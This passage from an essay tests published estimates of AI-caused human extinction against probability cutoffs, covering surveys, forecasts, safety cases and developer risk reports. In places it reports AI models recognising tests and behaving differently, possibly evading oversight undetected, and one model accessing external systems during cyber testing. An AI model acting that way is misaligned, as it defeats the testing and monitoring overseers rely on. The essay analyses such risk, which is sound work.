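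Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, down from 15% in 2023. Those who worry most about AI may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. In 2023, people who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else. An extreme assumption shows how much the missing answers could matter. In the latest survey, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions, with a mean of 18.2%. If everyone at the other addresses on the list of 19,874 put the risk at exactly zero, the mean would still be about 1.4%, or 140 times Buffon's cutoff. (The median would of course be zero.)

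The bigger problem is that respondents may have counted outcomes other than extinction. "Disempowerment" could mean that people permanently lose control of their future without anyone being killed. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers, since some respondents described other disasters in their comments. If extinction accounts for a tenth of the latest median, its chance is 1%, and a hundredth would make it 0.1%.

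Building AI systems and predicting their effects on the world are also different skills. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety research. This weakens both the low and the high estimates, because someone unfamiliar with the arguments may dismiss a real danger or repeat a number they have heard.

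### Forecasters, and a change of scale

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events over a year or two. Participants spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament's definition of extinction is much clearer than the one in the researcher surveys, and this may partly explain why its figures are lower.

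Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). AI accounted for about three percentage points of this.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked its panels a different question, about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, presents the survey as the best available attempt at a forecast and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high. The answers set an upper limit on the chance of extinction from AI, since extinction would count as such a disaster. If a disaster killed exactly 10% of people, each person's risk of dying in it would be, on average, a tenth of the disaster's probability.

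An experiment by Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the institute suggests that these estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. According to AI Impacts, they showed a group of respondents examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given under the ordinary prompt. If the surveyed researchers' earlier median of 5% fell by a factor of a million, it would be 1 in 20 million, which is below the cutoffs of Buffon, Condorcet and Borel's human scale but still 100 million times Monton's.

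AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, so rounding can't explain a median of 5%. It adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. This defends the median well, but it is less help with the lower quarter of the answers, at 1% or below, because AI Impacts accepts that many of those might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. So the surveys can't show how many researchers think the risk is below one in a million. The "1 in X" prompt isn't obviously more neutral, since an example about lightning suggests that the answer should be small.

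### Individual estimates

The most widely cited individual estimate is Toby Ord's. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. An existential catastrophe is anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* nonetheless reports his 1 in 6 as the probability of extinction.

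Several estimates from September 2026 are explicitly about everyone dying. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% in a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half, without giving a time frame. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

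Other well-known estimates are of catastrophe, which is vaguer than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving 10–25% to something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither estimate is specifically of extinction, and "catastrophic" can mean far less. For the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $10 million per life, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, so an expert who thought such an outcome likely might still think extinction almost impossible.

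The lowest widely quoted figure, below 0.01%, comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives no time period for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* pairs it with a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". If that scenario explains the low figure, the estimate already assumes that people will take precautions, so it is not evidence that the precautions are unnecessary.

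These individuals are a poor sample of expert opinion, since people with striking views are more likely to publish them. The organisers of the interviews in which Irving gave his figure found people through their own contacts, and safety staff were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% in the same series and called his own number absurdly high. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to who chose to attend.

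*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their agreement adds little evidence, because language models learn from text in which people often quote 10%.

### Beside the cutoffs

The last four columns show how many times smaller each estimate would have to be to reach the cutoff.

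| Estimate | Chance | Period | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Borel, human scale (1 in a million) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: LeCun | Below 0.01% | None given | At most 1 | At most 14 | At most 100 | At most 200 billion |
| Low: median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | To 2100 | 38 | 550 | 3,800 | 7.6 trillion |
| Middle: Metaculus, March 2026 | About 3% | To 2100 | 300 | 4,300 | 30,000 | 60 trillion |
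| Middle: median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | None given | 1,000 | 14,000 | 100,000 | 200 trillion |
| Middle: Ord, 2020 | 10% | 100 years | 1,000 | 14,000 | 100,000 | 200 trillion |
| High: Irving, 2026 | About 50% | None given | 5,000 | 72,000 | 500,000 | 1 quadrillion |

Only LeCun's figure is below any of these cutoffs, and "below 0.01%" is precise enough only to place it below Buffon's. Borel's terrestrial limit of 10⁻¹⁵ suits extinction better than his human-scale limit. It is about twice Monton's cutoff, so the factors for it are about half those in the last column.

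Buffon, Condorcet and Borel based their human cutoffs on the chance of dying within a day, while the AI estimates cover decades or have no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10% is a daily risk of about 1 in 350,000, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs but about three times Borel's. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1 in 35,000 a day, below Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 7.5 million a day, below all three.

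The choice of period can reverse the result, so the period should be the one the decision covers. Nobody would dismiss a 10% chance of dying on an operating table because the risk per second was tiny. A government deciding whether to let companies build a system that will operate for decades should consider the risk over those decades. Someone asking whether to worry about AI this afternoon can reasonably use the much smaller risk for that afternoon.

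Journalists also often change the period an estimate covers. The L.A. Times article correctly applied Hubinger's estimate to the next decade, which ends in 2036, but the summary above it used "this decade". If the same 10% risk covered only the years through 2030, the yearly risk would more than double.

### Kosonen's reply to the Low Risks Argument

Kosonen considers the Low Risks Argument, her name for the claim that existential risks are so improbable that people should act as though they won't happen. She asks whether cutoffs undermine longtermism, the view that our most important decisions usually matter most for their effect on the far future. If people are permitted to treat extinction as impossible, they have much less reason to spend money preventing it.

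Kosonen first asks which period the argument covers, since humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. Even within the next century, she finds several risks above any reasonable cutoff. Besides Ord's figures, she cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who say that even a very conservative assessment would put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within 100 years at 1 in 1,000 or more. A 1 in 1,000 chance is ten times Buffon's cutoff.

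The argument for cutoffs is stronger for some other dangers. Kosonen puts the chance that a large asteroid causes human extinction in the next 100 years at about 1 in 15 billion. This is below every everyday cutoff, and with 8 billion people alive it means about half an expected death. So cutoffs may justify ignoring large asteroids even if they don't justify ignoring AI.

A defender could still divide the danger into smaller outcomes. Kosonen imagines someone who treats extinction between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 as one outcome and extinction in the following hour as another. If Ord's 10% falls evenly over the century, each hour has a chance of about 1 in 9 million, so under the naive rule a cutoff of one in a million would exclude every hour. Under Monton's cutoff, each outcome could cover at most about 15 microseconds.

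Kosonen had suggested grouping outcomes of equal value to prevent this kind of division, but that doesn't work here because extinction a day later gives everyone another day of life. The two dates therefore differ slightly in value and would still count separately. She calls it absurd to divide the outcomes and then ignore them, because the same method would dismiss extinction however likely it was overall. She argues that no acceptable way of defining outcomes would make a risk of 1 in 6 or 1 in 10 negligible.

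The tail rule avoids the problem because it trims only the two ends of the range, however finely anyone divides the outcomes. Kosonen argues that it would also count extinction even if the chance were far below the cutoff, because extinction is probably not at either end. The future might be much better than extinction, or it might be worse if the suffering of people and animals outweighs everything good in their lives, and she thinks neither possibility is negligible.

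Suppose a chooser has a cutoff of one in a million, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the future will be worse than extinction and a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction. She ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of one in a million. Those are all futures she ranks below extinction, so the 1 in 10 million chance of extinction still counts, and a policy that removed it would get full credit for doing so. Under the same rule, the patient considering a knee operation could ignore her possible death only because nothing on her list was worse.

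This depends on a ranking that many people would reject. Someone who cares only about the deaths of people now alive would rank extinction as the worst outcome, and the tail rule would then remove a chance of 1 in 10 million completely. But it would hardly affect the larger estimates, since a 10% chance of extinction would still count as 9.9999%.

Kosonen raises an objection to her own argument. People adopt cutoffs to ignore very improbable things, so a rule that counts a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction may seem to miss the point. A critic could instead compare each option with what would happen anyway and ignore improbable differences. The relevant chance is then the chance that one person's action prevents extinction, which is much smaller than the risk itself. On Kosonen's cautious assumptions, AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and spending $1 billion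 on safety would lower that to 0.099%. A $10,000 donation would then lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which is below every cutoff except Monton's and the two Borel set for the Earth and the universe.

She answers, as she did about the missiles and the asteroid, that people should consider what they can achieve together. The full $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is still below Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's cutoff and Borel's human limit. So this version of the objection is stronger than the Low Risks Argument, and it doesn't require the claim that extinction is unlikely.

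### When nobody can measure the risk

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support figures like Hubinger's 10%, and that stating a guess as a percentage makes it sound scientific. She is right that nobody can derive such a figure from past cases. AI Impacts treats its respondents' forecasts as rough estimates that need more careful study, and doesn't claim they are reliable.

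Waiting won't test the estimates very well. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and another gives it 0.1%. Ten safe years would barely favour the second forecaster, because the first had given that outcome a 90% probability and the second 99.9%. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to record it. Superforecasters have good records on other questions, but predicting next year's events is a different task from predicting the effects of a new technology by 2100.

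Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that attention to speculative disasters distracts people from the harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. This may well be a good reason to spend money differently, but someone could accept it and still think that a 1% chance of extinction is far too large to ignore.

The lack of data is also a problem for anyone who wants to apply a cutoff, because she needs some reason to think that the risk is below it. Suppose she gives the surveyed researchers' 10% only a 1 in 100 chance of being right and otherwise assumes that the risk is zero. Her own probability is then

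0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

which is ten times Buffon's cutoff and a thousand times Borel's human limit. To get below Borel's limit, she must give the researchers' figure less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. To get below Monton's, she must give it less than 1 in 200 trillion.

A critic can object that this method is too generous, since Pascal's mugger could also ask for a small weight and then name a large number. But Pascal has only the mugger's word, so he can put the chance at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The researchers' figure comes from hundreds of people who work on the technology, many of whom would be better off professionally if it were safe. They may be badly wrong, and the definitions and question wording probably inflate their answers, but it is much harder to justify being 99.999% sure that they are badly wrong.

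## 2023–2026: could AI extinction risk fall below a defensible cutoff?

Every estimate in the last section's table except LeCun's is above every everyday cutoff. Someone who wants to treat extinction from AI as impossible must therefore either divide the risk into smaller pieces or produce evidence that the whole risk is much smaller than people estimate. The median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% over 100 years is a convenient figure for testing both approaches.

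### Days, models and training runs

Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk is about 1.4 in a million per day. That is below the cutoffs of Buffon and Condorcet but above Borel's. The risk falls below Monton's cutoff only over intervals of about 30 millionths of a second or less.

Companies can also divide the risk among themselves and their products. Suppose ten companies share it equally, each releases ten models a year, and each model takes ten training runs (the long computing jobs that produce or improve a model).

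| Piece of the 5% | Pieces in a century | Chance of extinction | Cutoffs it falls below | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 10 | 1 in 200 | None | 40 million |
| One model | 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Buffon, Condorcet | 40,000 |
| One day | 36,525 | 1 in 730,000 | Buffon, Condorcet | 11,000 |
| One training run | 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | Buffon, Condorcet, Borel (human scale) | 4,000 |
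| 30 millionths of a second | About 100 trillion | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | All four | 0.000004 |

If ten rival companies each applied Borel's human limit to one training run at a time, they could all ignore the risk of every run, even though the runs together carry 400 million expected deaths. Getting under Monton's cutoff this way is much harder, because it would take 100 trillion separate decisions about AI, and nobody will make that many.

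The mathematician Olle Häggström describes how such pieces build up. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes up a term from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson put his own at 2%, for AI development as a whole. Häggström points out that if OpenAI's chief executive accepted 2% for the release of GPT-5, he would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, and rivals could accept it for their own models. After 35 releases, the chance that one of them had ended humanity would be

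1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

A much smaller limit on each release has the same defect. If each of the table's 10,000 models carried a risk just under one in a million, the total would be about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths.

Aaronson's 2% is a limit on acceptable risk. He counts the danger but thinks the risk is worth taking because advanced AI might save people from other disasters. Häggström thinks some risks are small enough to ignore, and gives 10⁻³⁰ as an example, but he hesitates at one in a million. He calculates 8,000 expected deaths at that risk, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he won't call releasing the product wrong on that basis alone, because the calculation multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous loss.

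A government official who writes one rule for all AI releases is making a single decision, so she should compare the total chance of extinction from those releases with her cutoff. A company might argue that its models differ so much that it should judge each one separately, but that argument doesn't apply to a rule that covers every release.

### Would somebody else build it anyway?

A developer has a better argument than its small share of the total. It can say that if it stopped, its rivals would build an equally dangerous system, so that its own work adds almost nothing. What it adds is

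P(extinction if it builds) − P(extinction if it doesn't)

If the risk is 5% either way, the difference is zero, and the developer doesn't need a cutoff at all.

But the difference is close to zero only if the developer can be almost certain about its rivals. Let q be the chance that somebody else would build an equally dangerous system. The developer then adds 5% × (1 − q) to the risk of extinction. If q is 99%, the added risk is 1 in 2,000, or 4 million expected deaths. The added risk is below one in a million only if q is above 99.998%, and I doubt that anyone can predict the behavior of companies and governments that well.

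The companies themselves act as though their rivals' behavior can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rules for handling severe risks, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements and wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone (Lehane, September 2026). Asking for such rules would be pointless if rivals were going to build the same systems regardless.

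A developer also brings the danger forward by a year if a rival would otherwise build the same system a year later. A 5% chance that 8 billion people each lose a year of life is an expected loss of 400 million years, the same as if 10 million people died with 40 years left to live. This assumes nobody would have used the extra year to make the system safer. A leading company's choice probably affects the date. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought that if Anthropic kept going while the others slowed down, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that can do most mental work as well as people.

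A developer may instead argue that it is more careful than its rivals, so its participation lowers the total risk. This may be true, and it would be a good reason to build. But a developer that treats the risk as zero cannot use this argument, because lowering a risk has no value if the risk already counts as zero.

If the argument works for one company, it works for all ten. Each could then excuse its part in the danger they create together, just as each person could excuse not launching a missile at the asteroid. The argument does not excuse a government that could stop all ten.

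### How reliable would the safety argument have to be?

A developer could also try to make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases. "Acceptably safe" is a weaker standard than "negligibly dangerous". To show that the danger is negligible, a developer must also account for the chance that the argument itself is wrong, as Ord and colleagues did for particle colliders.

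Suppose that extinction is impossible if the safety case is sound, and that its chance is 5% if the case is flawed. Then

P(extinction) = 0.05 × P(the case is flawed)

To claim a risk below one in a million, the developer must be sure that fewer than 1 in 50,000 such safety cases are flawed. Buffon's cutoff requires fewer than 1 in 500, and Monton's fewer than 1 in 100 trillion. Ord and colleagues thought that more than one in a thousand published scientific arguments are flawed. If an AI safety case were wrong one time in a thousand, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, or 400,000 expected deaths. Buffon's cutoff would treat that risk as negligible, but Condorcet's and Borel's would not.

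So AI risk could fall below Buffon's cutoff if developers' safety cases were as reliable as good physics papers. Two cases of that quality with independent weaknesses would both be flawed only one time in a million, which would lower the risk to about 1 in 20 million.

The 5% is also too high for any single model now in use, because it covers a century of systems, most of them more capable than today's. Suppose the chance of extinction from a current model would be only 1 in 10,000 if its safety case were flawed. A safety case with a 99% chance of being right would then bring the risk down to one in a million. That may be achievable, but the result would apply to only one model, and the developer would need a stronger case for each more capable successor.

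Testing alone can't provide that reliability. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and that testers can't trust the results if the model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The number of tests also limits what they can show. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios. If a model passed 3,000 of them without a failure, and they were typical of real use, this would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million scenarios. Anthropic says that its alignment testing still has limits. Physicists could rely on the 10⁴⁷ collisions that cosmic rays had already made, but there has been no natural trial of machines that are much more capable than people.

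### What developers say about their own models

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's models in use that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It rated the risk from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, left it unchanged.

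Each verdict is a word or two, with no probability attached. The company probably didn't have philosophers' cutoffs in mind when it wrote "not negligible", but taken literally, the phrase means that nobody should ignore the risk. Even if the company had given a probability of catastrophe, that number wouldn't apply directly to extinction, because a catastrophe can fall far short of killing everyone.

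The August verdict rests on a chain of claims, also in words, and we can ask what they would have to mean. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company claims that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, so that prevention fails 40% of the time. Suppose also that one failure in 100 leads to extinction. Then

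P(extinction) = P(hidden misalignment) × 0.4 × 0.01

This is below one in a million only if "very unlikely" means less than 1 in 4,000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the same phrase for any chance up to 10%. Two of Anthropic's four supporting claims use the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely", so I don't think the report supports a figure as low as 1 in 4,000.

Anthropic's lines of argument are also not independent. It lists as limitations that its models may be better at evading oversight undetected than it believes, and may more often know they are being tested. If so, the tests, the monitoring and the good record of earlier models could all mislead the company at the same time. When two arguments share a weakness, their one-in-a-thousand chances of error can't simply be multiplied to get one in a million.

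Several events in 2026 bear on how reliable such arguments are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the rating rose to "low" because recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had made the company more uncertain. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left those filters off in exchanges with contractors for eleven months. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they made that model dangerous,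 but it wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

None of this came close to killing everyone, and a company that publishes its mistakes and raises its own risk rating deserves some credit. But a few such surprises are enough to undermine a claim that fewer than 1 in 50,000 safety arguments fail, and these all came within a year. Axios also quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of an internal model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability.

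Outside reviewers could supply an independent check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that the survey of model use cited in the report, which had problems with sample size and framing, provided little evidence about the overall risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had less information because they relied solely on the company's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can catch bad reasoning, but they can't easily find facts that the company has missed.

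In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped correct the safety argument for the Brookhaven collider, called on the companies building superintelligence to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as PC Gamer reported. His own calculation gave 90%. He wants several companies to agree on a method and apply it, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety measures.

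A number would be easier to criticise than "low", and differences between companies would be informative. But a company's calculation assumes that its own argument is sound, so somebody still has to account for the chance that it isn't. The constant is named after a physicist who, according to Bethe, made up his famous figure of three in a million. A made-up figure of one in a million from an AI company could do more harm than a vague word, because an official could compare it with a cutoff and stop worrying.

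### The case for a far lower figure

Shendruk's complaint that no data lie behind the estimates can be used to argue for rounding the risk down to zero. In its essay, Rethink Priorities asks how sensitive our evidence is to the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. If the evidence can't distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, or 1 in a million from zero, a person might reasonably treat the risk as zero and turn to problems she can measure.

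The philosopher David Thorstad argues for assigning very low probabilities instead of rounding small ones down to zero. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he criticises people who defend a surprising claim about the future by giving it "just" a 1% chance and pointing to the enormous stakes. He thinks such claims, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk, are initially implausible and that nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome that.

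He supports this with an invented rival, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. This would be terrible, but he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can invent any number of such stories, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. A strong claim about the future should therefore get a trivial probability by default, and people who want a higher one must argue for it.

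Thorstad also points out that small chances multiply. The longtermist case for preventing extinction often depends on a high risk now, a steep fall in that risk within a few centuries, a very low risk for perhaps a million years after that, a huge future population and a decision theory that counts tiny chances. If someone defends eight independent assumptions by assigning each a 1% probability, the probability that all eight hold is 10⁻¹⁶, below even Monton's cutoff.

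### What poor evidence can justify

This objection is strong against arguments that rely on vast numbers of future people, but much weaker against the claim that AI might kill the people now alive, which needs fewer assumptions. Häggström assumes that people can build machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to seize control, that they can do so fairly soon, and that such machines may develop goals very different from ours unless someone prevents it. For extinction to follow, prevention must also fail and the machines must kill everyone. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, the combined chance is about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000, still above Condorcet's cutoff. To bring it below one in a million, the steps must average about 6% or less. Anyone who believes that is making five rather confident claims, or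 one or two extremely confident ones, and a lack of evidence doesn't support such confidence.

The comparison with carols also depends on how much detail a claim contains. A story in which a particular system kills everyone by a particular method on a particular date deserves a tiny probability. "AI causes human extinction somehow" covers all such stories, and their probabilities add up. David Mathers, commenting on Thorstad's post, noted two more differences: nobody seriously argues for the time of carols, and people want to survive, so they are likely to work towards a future in which the risk stays low. (His second point helps the claim that the danger will pass, more than the claim that it is high now.)

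Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad criticized, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had argued that a claim can matter a great deal even if it is probably false, just as people insure their homes although a fire is unlikely. To dismiss such a claim, he said, a critic has to show that its probability is negligible. Chappell added that reasonable people start from different views about what is plausible, and that neither side can presume its own view is correct until the other argues extensively against it. That seems fair, and it means that others can't simply assume a probability of 5% any more than Thorstad can assume one in a billion.

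No past technology has wiped us out, but that record doesn't settle the question. Suppose people have introduced 1,000 powerful technologies. Laplace's rule, which gave Buffon's fourteen successes a 1 in 16 chance of failure on the next trial, gives the next technology a 1 in 1,002 chance of causing extinction. That is about ten times Buffon's cutoff, and reaching Borel's would take a clean record of about a million technologies. The rule is crude because most technologies plainly can't kill everyone, and the record is much shorter for the few that might.

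Evidence too coarse to distinguish a 5% risk from a one-in-a-million risk can't establish that the risk is one in a million. Rounding down means choosing the bottom of the wide range that the evidence allows. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small, while Thorstad puts the burden on those who claim it is large. I think Thorstad's rule is sensible for deciding what to believe about the distant future, but Häggström's is better for deciding what a company may do to 8 billion people who haven't agreed to it. Similarly, we ask drug makers for evidence that a new drug is safe, rather than approving it because nobody has measured its dangers.

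The best argument left for rounding down is that the uncertainty runs both ways. AI might prevent a pandemic or a war that would otherwise kill everyone, as Aaronson hopes. If that chance is just as obscure as the danger, the two may cancel, just as the chance that dropping a pencil ends the world cancels the chance that holding on to it does. This would be persuasive if the only choices were to build advanced AI now or never. But developers can also build it later, with better evidence, which would delay most of the benefits rather than lose them. We can at least estimate the harm from delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, waiting a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. The wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000. People can reasonably disagree about whether a year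 would achieve that much, but they can't settle it by setting the chance of extinction to zero.
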